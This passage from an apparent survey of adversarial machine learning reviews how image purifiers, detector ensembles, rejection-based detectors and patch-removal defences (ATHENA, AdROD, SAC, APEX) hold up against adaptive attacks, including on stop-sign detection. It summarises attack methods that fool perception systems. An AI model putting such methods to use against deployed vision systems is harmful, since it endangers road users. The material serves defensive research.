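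The attacks transferred 80.4% of the time on average, counting the bare classifier as one of the targets. For the eight purifiers alone, the average was about 79.5%, with rates ranging from 58.0% for ContrastDiff, a diffusion purifier, to 96.2% for a filter that adds noise and blurs. The attack beat DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for a static attack on the bare classifier.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, as the table shows. The mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its surroundings.

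| Target | Attack built on the diffusion purifier | Attack built on the mean filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 94.2% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 58.0% | 8.8% |

Purifiers show the same lopsided pattern as detectors. An attack that survives a strong purifier usually survives a weak one too, so adding a lightweight filter to a diffusion purifier probably helps little against an attacker who targets the purifier.

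Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the positions in an image where changes survive purification. They added random changes to images and recorded, for every position, whether the purified output still depended on the change. The resulting maps were similar for every pair of purifiers. Strong purifiers leave fewer positions that an attack can use, and an attack restricted to those positions has a good chance of getting through the other purifiers.

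The 80.4% needs some caution. Every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier, so some of the transfer may come from fooling that classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier cannot be enough for transfer, because attacks built on the mean filter did not also beat DiffPure. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how far transfer would fall if each purifier had a different classifier. Some of the successes may also be mistakes that the systems would have made without an attack. Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system handled correctly before the attack, yet they list clean accuracies of only 87.0% to 97.8% for the purifiers.

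The bigger limit is that the study tested purifiers only one at a time, never stacked. It left out detectors on the grounds that a detector behaves like an ordinary extra classifier and should not share weaknesses in this way, though the results with Gong's and Metzen's detectors suggest that some do. It also did not test transfer between families, such as from a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier. Among adversarially trained classifiers, transfer averaged only 5.8% at the same budget, partly because attacks built directly on those classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on several purifiers, but it provides very little evidence about combining a purifier with a different kind of defence.

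### Tests that stop too early

The natural response is to train the parts of a combined defence to fail differently. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three ensembles (groups of networks that decide together) that had been trained with this aim on CIFAR-10.

| How the networks differ | Budget | Accuracy reported by the designers | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learns a different yes-or-no split of the classes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
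| Training rewards different runner-up guesses | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Each computes with a different numerical precision | 0.031 | 13.5% (at 0.1) | 1.5% |

A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255, and 0.01 is about 2.5/255.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the second ensemble without needing any insight into its diversity training. Its designers had tested it with several attacks, but three of these were closely related and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then tried a different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. After a few repeats, it had fooled the ensemble on every image.

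In the first ensemble, the networks' outputs went through a squashing function and then two logarithms, which made the gradients numerically useless. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations from the attack's calculation. A defence with more parts has more places where a gradient can break by accident, and a broken gradient looks just like robustness in the results.

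Designers can also test a defence with an attack that has the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence, which they first expected to hold, in which a classifier picks a label and that label's own detector accepts or rejects the input. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for wrong labels in general. Only the detector for the chosen label had to accept the input, so the attack used part of its perturbation budget on detectors that did not affect the result. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

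They suggest a simple check for such mistakes. An adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence, and if it doesn't, the adaptive attack is probably badly built. In one case, a defence that mixes each input with other images scored 63.4% against an attack that ignored the mixing and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. A better adaptive attack cut the score to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without the mixing.

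Adding a layer can even reduce robustness. *ME-Net*, another of the thirteen defences, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. *ME-Net* reports about 50% robust accuracy when this is combined with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%. The likely reason is that the reconstruction step weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

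### ATHENA: many transformations and a vote

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020; Ying Meng, not the Meng of MagNet) accepted in *ATHENA* that small ensembles of weak defences fail and proposed large ones. Each member transforms the image, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, and classifies the result with a network trained on images transformed in the same way. The system takes a majority vote or averages the members' outputs. The version for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 22 members, and the version for MNIST has 72.

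Variety did help against static attacks. Under one of them, a randomly chosen member got 52.25% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images wrong, compared with 34.64% for the average of all 22 members and 50.4% for an adversarially trained network. In most tests, ensembles that mixed different kinds of transformation beat ensembles made only of rotations or only of shifts.

Meng and colleagues tested the majority vote with a greedy white-box attack. The attack picks one member, adds a fast-gradient change that targets it, and checks which members now fail. It repeats this with another member until enough of them fail or the total change reaches a set fraction of the image's size.

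| Limit on the change | Roughly, in brightness steps | Votes fooled | Members fooled on average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 7.4% | about 1 of 22 | under 2 s |
| 0.275 | 35 | 71.8% | 18 of 22 | 34 s |

The brightness steps are for a picture of medium brightness with the change spread evenly.

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because an attack that fools one member out of 22 has hardly begun to attack the ensemble. The greedy method adds up single-step changes aimed at different members, and a later change may undo an earlier one. He and colleagues had already shown a better method, minimising the summed loss of all the networks in one search. Meng and colleagues also ran an attack that averaged over the members, and it did better as it gained access to more of them. But the pattern also had to survive random rotations, noise and shifts of up to a quarter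 of the picture, which probably used up much of the budget. We can therefore infer little from either test about how ATHENA would fare against a well-built attack.

Meng and colleagues also count the attacker's computing time as protection, since the attack takes 34 seconds, 170 times as long as a static attack. That might deter someone who has to attack thousands of images, but not someone designing a sticker for one stop sign, who can let a computer run for days. The defender, by contrast, needs about 22 times the memory of a single network at all times and has to run all 22 networks on every frame.

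They then put a detector in front of the MNIST version. It caught 89.8% of the white-box attacks, and the detector and vote together handled more than 90% correctly at every attack strength. However, those attacks were not designed to evade the detector, which was adapted from Feinman's. On CIFAR-10, attacks built against the other two detectors had passed Feinman's detector more than 90% of the time.

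### AdROD: new detectors for every frame

ATHENA's members stay the same once trained, so an attacker who steals them can keep studying them. AdROD, by Wu and colleagues, replaces the members on every frame. A small network turns random noise into corrections to the weights of a standard object detector, so ten noise draws produce ten slightly different detectors. The same noise determines how to shuffle the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image before it enters that detector, and each detector is trained to process its own shuffled version. Training uses only clean images and penalises detectors whose weights are too similar.

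In its simplest form, AdROD reports every object that any of its ten detectors finds. A patch must therefore fool all ten to hide a stop sign, which is the situation the independence argument describes. Wu and colleagues ran ablation tests, which removed parts of the design, using a static patch that hid the sign from the undefended detector 72.8% of the time.

| Ten detectors with | Attack success | mAP50 on ordinary images |
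|---|---|---|
| No added diversity | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| Different weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Different pixel shuffling only | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

If the two kinds of diversity had worked independently, each cutting attack success by the same proportion as it did alone, together they would have reduced it to about 43%. They reduced it to 19.5%, so here they reinforced each other. The ten detectors still do not fail independently. Ten independent detectors that each missed the sign 72.8% of the time would all miss it together only about 4% of the time.

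The last column shows the loss from accepting any detection, which lets in many false ones. A refined version, AdROD-I, recovers most of this loss. Wu and colleagues noticed that detectors disagree more about a patched object than about an ordinary false detection, so AdROD-I keeps a low-confidence detection only where disagreement is high. This raised mAP50 to 54.1% without making the patch more effective, but AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long per frame as the plain detector.

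In the adaptive tests, Wu and colleagues let the attacker know everything except the noise that AdROD would draw at run time. The attacker optimised a patch against the base detector together with two or ten stand-in detectors. The table shows the success rates against AdROD-I.

| Attacker has | Two stand-ins | Ten stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Base detector and old generated weights | 24.1% | 18.4% |
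| Base detector and generator | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| All of these | 24.5% | 16.9% |

The static patch, built on the base detector alone, succeeded 19.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust, since the worst case is only about six percentage points higher. But all three attacks with ten stand-ins did worse than the static patch, and with two stand-ins the attacker with full knowledge did slightly worse than the one who lacked the old weights. More knowledge cannot hurt an attacker, who can ignore it, so this is the warning sign that Tramèr and colleagues describe. The patches made with ten stand-ins also hid the sign from the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time, so the search had mostly failed to produce a working patch. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hiding an object from many detectors at once. That may be right, but a longer or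 better search might still find such a patch.

Their second adaptive attack has a flawed objective. To get around AdROD-I's use of disagreement, the objective includes a term that rewards patches for making the stand-in detectors agree. Detectors also agree when they all detect the sign correctly, so the term can reward a patch that does nothing. The attack's success against AdROD-I fell at every setting of this term.

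The road tests are encouraging, but they used neither adaptive attack. Outdoors, a printed patch hid a stop sign from the undefended detector in every frame taken between 8 and 4 metres away, while AdROD-I missed the sign in 2.5% of frames on average over the approach. On video from another team's vehicle, which had a wider camera view, AdROD-I cut one patch's success rate from 75.9% to 31.0% and another's from 71.9% to 21.9%.

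Wang and colleagues warn against defences that choose among several modules at random. If one attack works on all the modules, hiding which one is running doesn't help. MagNet's random choice among autoencoders failed for this reason. AdROD has the same potential weakness, because each of its detectors is a small correction to one base detector. Its ablation partly supports the warning, since different weights alone lowered attack success by only nine points. Most of the protection came from giving each detector a differently shuffled picture and training it to read that picture. The purifiers that Wang and colleagues tested have nothing comparable, and the attacks on them were faint changes to the whole image instead of patches, so the 80.4% result does not carry over to AdROD.

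Fresh randomness also suits stop-sign detection, because a patch has to work in many consecutive frames to make a car miss the sign. An attacker who needs only one bad frame would instead benefit from every new draw. If AdROD-I missed a patched sign in 25.7% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss three in a row 1.7% of the time. Misses probably cluster, though, because the patch, lighting and viewing angle hardly change from one frame to the next, and this would make three in a row more likely. Establishing how well AdROD works would require optimising a patch, with many restarts, until its success rate against newly generated detectors stopped rising.

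## Whether an option to reject makes robustness easier

MagNet, feature squeezing and many other layered defences rely on the intuition that it is easier to notice that someone has tampered with a picture than to work out what it originally showed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, if computing time does not matter, the option to reject increases the perturbation budget a defence can withstand by at most a factor of two. The proof also gives a quick way to judge a detector's published score without designing an attack.

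### What counts as an error

In Tramèr's terms, a detector is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means that it gives no label. It is robust on a clean image x with true label y, at a budget of ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It labels x itself as y.
- It outputs either y or ⊥ for every changed image x̂ within distance ε of x.

The robust risk with detection is the share of images on which the detector fails:

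R(ε) = average over (x, y) of [ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

Here f is the detector, d measures distance, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy with rejection is 1 minus this risk. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, but rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

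The theorem also covers a layered defence such as MagNet, because the whole defence is a single function from an image to a label or ⊥. Tramèr assumes deterministic functions for simplicity but notes that the results extend to randomised ones.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that a detector is robust on a certain share of images at budget ε. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier, with no reject output, that is robust on at least the same share at ε/2 and at least as accurate on clean images. Given an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

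1. It runs the detector and outputs the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. Any input x′ in the search is within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality,

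d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector must therefore reject x′ or label it correctly, so the search cannot return a wrong label. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂.

Suppose an image is a single number, a clean stop sign is 10, and ε is 8. The detector outputs "stop sign" from 7 to 12 and "speed limit" from 18.5 upwards, and rejects everything else. It is robust on this sign, since every value from 2 to 18 gives "stop sign" or a rejection. An attacker with a budget of ε/2 = 4 moves the sign to 14, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from 10 to 18, where the detector accepts only 10 to 12, and outputs "stop sign". If the attacker could move the sign to 15, the search would run from 11 to 19 and might return "speed limit".

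The same rule applies to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two flipped digits but can correct only one. The message 001 is closest to 000, but 011 could be 000 with two flips or 111 with one. In this analogy, clean images are the valid messages and the attack's changes are the flipped digits.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

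Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into one that is robust at ε with an option to reject. The new classifier rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. If the original classifier mislabels x̂, a perturbed version of x at distance at most ε, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The original classifier labels that point correctly, so the new classifier rejects x̂.

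This direction lowers clean accuracy. Suppose the boundary between "stop sign" and "speed limit" on the number line is at 15, and the detector rejects everything within 4 of it, from 11 to 19. The classifier alone would have read a clean sign at 12 correctly, but the detector rejects it. For the sign at 10, the classifier alone gives the right answer for changes of up to 5. With the detector, the system avoids a wrong answer for changes of up to 9, but gives the right answer only for changes of up to 1. Widening the rejected band by one step on each side lets the system avoid wrong answers for changes one step larger, but shrinks the range in which it still reads the sign by the same amount.

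The loss of clean accuracy is large even for the best current models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. If those figures are accurate, applying the converse to this model gives a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255, but accuracy on clean images falls from 93.6% to 75.28%.

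### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. One team reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, counting rejections as successes. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The second claim implies a classifier that is just as robust at 4/255, though slow, even though it sounds more modest.

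The 79% is now out of date. Bunzel gives no result at 4/255, but the best model's score there must lie between its 75.28% at 8/255 and its 93.6% on clean images. Linear interpolation gives about 84%. The comparison with the 79% is loose because the newer ranking includes models trained on extra data. But 90% at 8/255 with rejection would probably still be remarkable.

Tramèr then applied the check to 14 real detectors. Many papers had reported only error rates, so the check uses a cautious estimate:

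robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + missed attacks + ordinary errors)

For example, Raghuram's detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which gives at least 56%. The table lists seven of the results, each under the name of the detector's first author.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
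| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Of the 14 detectors, all but Roth's and Jha's implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far better, which is true of most but not all. The classifier implied by Feinman's detector exceeded the known result by 7 points, and the one implied by an ImageNet detector by only 2. None of the detector papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification.

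The most likely explanation is weak testing, since the vast majority of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks. He et al. had already evaded both Feinman's detector and feature squeezing on every image they attacked. Adaptive tests could also mislead. Raghuram's test allowed changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace one digit with another, so a high score for the detector mainly shows that the attack was poor.

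A detector that passes the check may still be weak, because the check only identifies claims that would be surprising if true. The check is also less informative for certified defences, whose scores are proven. Their results do, however, show the factor of two almost exactly, with a detector scoring about the same as a classifier at twice the perturbation size. One certified classifier achieved 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, and a certified detector from another team achieved 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

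A factor of two is a real benefit. The classifier that Tramèr used for comparison on CIFAR-10 kept 79% accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so it probably kept about 66% at 8/255. By the converse, a perfect rejection rule could have raised accuracy at 8/255 to 79%, roughly 13 points higher.

### Slow classifiers and changes without a metric

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use in practice. With a search radius of 4 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture has up to nine options, which gives up to about 10 to the power of 2,931 candidate pictures. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector that beats every fast classifier by more than a factor of two.

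Tramèr doubts that allowing a classifier to run slowly makes robustness much easier. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images used for training, which suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power. The classifier constructed from a detector needs no more training data than the detector does.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) have since proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that computing time can matter. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model. The tasks are specially built and generative, so one input can have many valid answers. The result weakens the general argument that extra computing time cannot help, but it gives no particular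 reason to expect a fast, highly robust detector of altered road signs.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which patch size does not. Two small patches in opposite corners of a picture do not combine into one patch of twice the area, and a single square covering both would cover nearly the whole picture. The number of changed pixels does obey the inequality, wherever the pixels are. The theorem therefore applies to a detector claimed to catch any change to a given number of pixels, but not to one claimed to catch only a single connected patch.

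### Later detectors and training methods

Several teams have since built practical versions of the converse. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) presents one called CPR, which runs ten PGD steps on each incoming CIFAR-10 picture and rejects the picture if the classifier's label changes. The steps can change each colour value by at most 1.4 brightness levels, a limit chosen so that CPR rejects about 5% of the clean pictures that the classifier gets right.

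CPR needs an adversarially trained base classifier. At 8/255, it reached 57.1% robust accuracy with rejection, compared with 50.0% for the same type of classifier when it rejected low-confidence pictures. The gain is modest, but the rejected band is also small. In theory, a band of 1.4 steps lets a classifier that withstands changes of 6.6 steps avoid mistakes at 8 steps.

The result easily passes Tramèr's check, since 57.1% at 4/255 would be unremarkable for a classifier. The adaptive attack searched for a wrong label that stayed likely both before and after CPR's PGD steps. It relied partly on BPDA, whose approximate gradients led to an overestimate of DiffPure's robustness, so CPR's true score may be lower.

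*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tramèr's construction as needing too much computation to deploy and offers a faster detector. If a network's output can change only at a known maximum rate, a small attack cannot give the wrong class a large lead. Rejecting every picture whose top class has a small lead therefore catches all successful attacks within the budget. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known maximum rate, the version proven to catch all such attacks rejected 10.5% of clean pictures at an L2 budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at a budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness steps if spread evenly over the picture.

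For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful maximum rate, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one by running a ten-step attack on each input. The simpler of their two detectors reduces to a familiar rule: reject the picture if that attack changes its label. The attack uses the full budget ε, twice the search distance in Tramèr's converse. With a perfect search, the detector would reject every clean picture that an attacker could have turned into a mistake. Robust accuracy would then be no higher with rejection than without it, although the errors would be refusals instead of wrong labels.

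The false alarm rates fit this reading. On a normally trained network, the simpler detector rejected 29.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Adversarial training cut the other detector's rate at 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%. Such a detector is usable only to the extent that the classifier is already robust. The simpler detector also took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet picture, which is too slow for driving by Zhang and colleagues' own limit of tens of milliseconds.

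A second network can do the checking faster. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, on attacks that try to fool both. The system rejects a picture when the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. The two networks together take about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture. Adaptive attacks at 8/255 still got through 57.2% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Each attack aimed for a preset wrong label, so an attacker free to choose the easiest wrong label would probably do better.

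With a limit of 3.0, 95.6% of L2 attacks got through. Vashagh and Razavi-Far present this as a weakness against a different type of attack, but the L2 limit also allowed much larger changes. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a change within 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the L2 limit allows all such changes and many more. Pictures in STL-10, another dataset, have nine times as many pixels, which makes the same L2 limit much tighter, and only 37.6% of the L2 attacks got through there.

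Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used Tramèr's converse to design a defence that also uses the test pictures, attacked or not, to train its model. It scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier at the time. Only the 73.9% counts rejections as successes, so the comparison favours the defence. Still, the claim is plausible, because a fixed detector with that score would imply a classifier that scores 73.9% at 4/255, less than the 79% already achieved. The approach suits batches of stored pictures better than a car's camera feed, because a car cannot retrain its model before labelling each frame.

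The gains in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) are harder to believe. Under the paper's adaptive attack, a detector that looks for inconsistencies between network layers raised one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%. It raised another's, which had almost no robustness of its own, from 6.84% to 77.44%. If these scores are correct, the theorem gives a classifier with 77.44% accuracy at half the budget, with nearly all of its robustness coming from the detector. The paper's formula for predicting the combined scores also omits false alarms on clean pictures, which Tramèr counts as errors.

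Adversarial training does not always improve rejection. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many training methods and found that several improved robust accuracy but made the model's uncertainty a worse guide to its mistakes. Such a model makes fewer mistakes under attack, but a threshold on uncertainty is worse at catching those that remain. Their own method trains the network to keep both its label and its strength of evidence stable under attack, and they report that it improves both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Their main comparison used AutoAttack, which tries to change the label but ignores the rejection rule, so an attacker who also tried to keep the uncertainty low might do better.

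### When the attacker wants a rejection

If rejecting an attacked picture counted as an error instead of a success, robust accuracy with rejection would be no higher than ordinary robust accuracy, so the option to reject could not help. The value of rejection therefore depends on how much harm a missing label does.

One approach is to assign a penalty of 1 to each wrong label and a fixed penalty c to each rejection. *ATRO* (2020) points out that in tasks with two classes, there is no reason to reject if c is at least 1/2, since a coin toss is right half the time. If c is zero, the system can reject everything without penalty.

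Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty for rejecting an altered input should depend on how much it was altered. If a system rejects a barely altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may need to step in, even though the system could have read the sign correctly. Rejecting a heavily altered sign may be the best option. Their tests therefore count a rejection as an error when the change is below a set fraction of the attacker's budget.

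This rule exposed a serious weakness in CCAT, an earlier method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked pictures. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4, CCAT had 75.50% robust accuracy with rejection and rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. But CCAT could be made to reject 99.30% of the digits by changing each one by 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the budget. CPR did not have this problem on CIFAR-10, where its error stayed at 42.9% even when rejecting a picture changed by up to a tenth of the budget counted as an error.

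If a car has no fallback and missing a stop sign is as dangerous as misreading it, adding the detector in the number-line example makes the attacker's job easier. The classifier alone reads the sign at 10 correctly until an attacker moves it by 5, but the detector rejects it after a change of only 1.

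## Adversarial patches: finding, masking and refilling part of an image

An adversarial patch changes only part of an image, so a defence that finds the patch can discard that part and run the perception model on the rest. When an attack changes every pixel, a defence can only repair the whole image or refuse to label it. Discarding just the patch still gives the driving software its labels and boxes, so an attacker cannot succeed simply by causing the defence to reject the image.

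Removing a patch can also help a detector find objects that the patch does not touch. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) note in *Segment and Complete* that object detectors use an object's surroundings as a clue, so a small patch can disturb a network's internal representation of much of the image.

This approach assumes that the attack is a patch. *PBCAT* (2025) calls patches the simplest kind of physical attack and criticises most existing defences for covering only patches. Attackers can also print a misleading texture on clothing, and a defence that removed a whole coat would remove most of the person wearing it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list further attacks that use projected light, shadows, infrared bulbs and sound.

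### Segment and Complete

Liu and colleagues' defence, SAC, puts three steps in front of an unchanged object detector:

1. A segmentation network estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a patch, and marks those above 0.5.
2. A completion step extends the marked area to one or more full squares.
3. SAC sets the pixels in those squares to black and passes the picture to the detector.

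The completion step repairs what the segmenter missed, which makes SAC a layered defence. Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter first on pictures with patches built to fool the detector, then on patches built to fool the segmenter itself. This second stage needs no human labelling, because the training program sets the position of each patch.

The completion step comes with a conditional guarantee. Let M be the true mask of an s-by-s patch, M̂ the segmenter's mask, and d(M̂, M) the number of pixels on which they differ. The final mask covers the entire patch if

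d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerated error. To achieve this, SAC considers every s-by-s square in the picture and blacks out all those that differ from M̂ by at most γs² pixels. If the error is within the tolerance, the true patch must be one of them. For example, a 100-by-100 patch has 10,000 pixels. If the segmenter finds 8,000 of them and wrongly marks 500 elsewhere, the masks differ by 2,500 pixels, so any γ of at least 0.25 guarantees full coverage.

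A high γ also blacks out more of the image outside the patch, so in practice SAC starts at γ = 0.1, raises it to 0.37, then 0.56 and so on, and stops as soon as any square qualifies. It tries several patch sizes because the real size is unknown.

This search weakens the guarantee. Suppose the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, but the attacker gets the segmenter to mark only a 75-by-75 square inside it. That square exactly matches one of the sizes SAC tries, so the search stops at γ = 0.1, although the true patch differs from the marked area by 44%. More than a third of the patch stays visible. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on the full system produced patches with more structured noise, apparently aimed at the completion step. SAC is not a certified defence in any case, because nothing limits the segmenter's error.

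The table compares SAC with one-step defences on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each picture has a 100-by-100 patch at a random place. The scores are mAP50 in per cent. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) blurs regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

| Defence | No attack | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
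| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The filters lost most of their benefit once the attacker took them into account, while SAC's score fell by one point. Most of SAC's robustness came from the second training stage. Under adaptive attack, the segmenter scored 18.7% after the first stage, 40.5% after the second and 44.0% with completion. Completion helped more on xView, a dataset of overhead images, where it raised the score from 15.4% to 22.1%.

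Such a small gap between static and adaptive attacks is also the warning sign that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of computing gradients through the completion step, and the simplest worked best, which suggests that the search for an attack was difficult.

The tests of SAC also included 138 photographs of printed patches meant to make a detector report a particular object. SAC cut the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from eleven successes to three.

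### Refilling the hole

Liu and colleagues suggest reconstructing the masked area instead of leaving it black. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, do this in a defence called APEX. (This is Jiayimei Wang, not the Wang of the study on shared weaknesses in purifiers.) APEX needs no training on patches and works as follows:

1. It runs an object detector with a very low confidence threshold of 0.1 and searches only inside the resulting boxes. A hiding attack usually pushes a person's score below the normal threshold, but seldom close to zero. Cropping also makes a small patch easier to notice, because there is less background to dilute it.
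2. It computes two maps of suspicious areas. One shows where a blurred block of pixels is statistically unlike its neighbours, and the other shows where edges change abruptly in strength or direction.
3. SAM, a general segmentation model, divides the picture into regions. APEX treats a region as a patch if the suspicious area covers more than 70% of it.
4. LaMa, an image-filling network, paints over a slightly enlarged version of that region, using the surroundings as a guide.

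The first map uses mutual information, which measures how much the brightness values in one block reveal about those in another:

MI(P, Q) = Σ p(u, v) · log[ p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v)) ]

Here p(u, v) is the share of positions at which block P has brightness u and block Q has brightness v. Neighbouring blocks in a natural picture tend to vary together. A patch's colours and textures are unrelated to those around it, so the mutual information drops at its border.

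Under AdvPatch, a common hiding attack, APEX raised Faster R-CNN's score for detecting people from 43.82% to 88.46%, while SAC raised it to 84.15%. APEX's advantage over SAC was larger against naturalistic patches, which resemble ordinary pictures such as dogs or cartoons. Against one of these, APEX scored 65.42% and SAC 48.89%.

APEX takes between 6.94 and 9.21 seconds per image on one A6000, a workstation graphics processor. A car at 100 km/h travels 193 to 256 m in that time. Wang and colleagues cut the figure to 1.21 seconds per image by processing different images in parallel on eight processors. This increases the number of images processed per minute, but a car would still wait about seven seconds for the result of each frame.

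### How removal goes wrong

A defence may fail to find the patch. When Wang and colleagues filmed people with a printed patch, SAC did not change the attack's success rate for any of the five detectors at either distance, so it presumably masked nothing. APEX cut the rate for Faster R-CNN at 1 m from 23.67% to 2.34%. On digital images, however, APEX located only 82% of AdvPatch patches and 62% of the cartoon-like ones. APEX also never examines a patch that lies outside every box from its first step, in which the detector found only 81% of the people in COCO pictures at the 0.1 threshold.

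It may also remove a real object. PAD, another defence that looks for regions unlike their surroundings, did worse than expected on the filmed patches because it covered parts of people's bodies. APEX made similar mistakes with faces in abstract paintings. It was also less effective on ordinary patterned clothes. Attacks succeeded 6.28% of the time with stripes and 6.97% with checks, compared with 1.86% with a white shirt under the same detector and distance. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested SAC on vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA, where its completion step covered too much of the picture. Under one attack, a version of SAC trained on attacked images scored 30.70%, worse than the 35.85% with no defence.

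Refilling can also add false content. The image does not show what was behind the patch, so the filling network might paint a plausible object that was never there, or empty road where a pedestrian stood. Wang and colleagues chose LaMa partly because they expected diffusion models and similar generators to add more false content. Both mistakes would lower APEX's detection score, but a single score does not distinguish errors that cause a needless stop from those that miss a pedestrian.

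### The 2025 patch benchmark

Teams had previously tested their defences with different patches, sizes and detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, using 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. They computed 94 patches and placed each on 1,000 images, for a total of 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they attached a patch to every labelled person.

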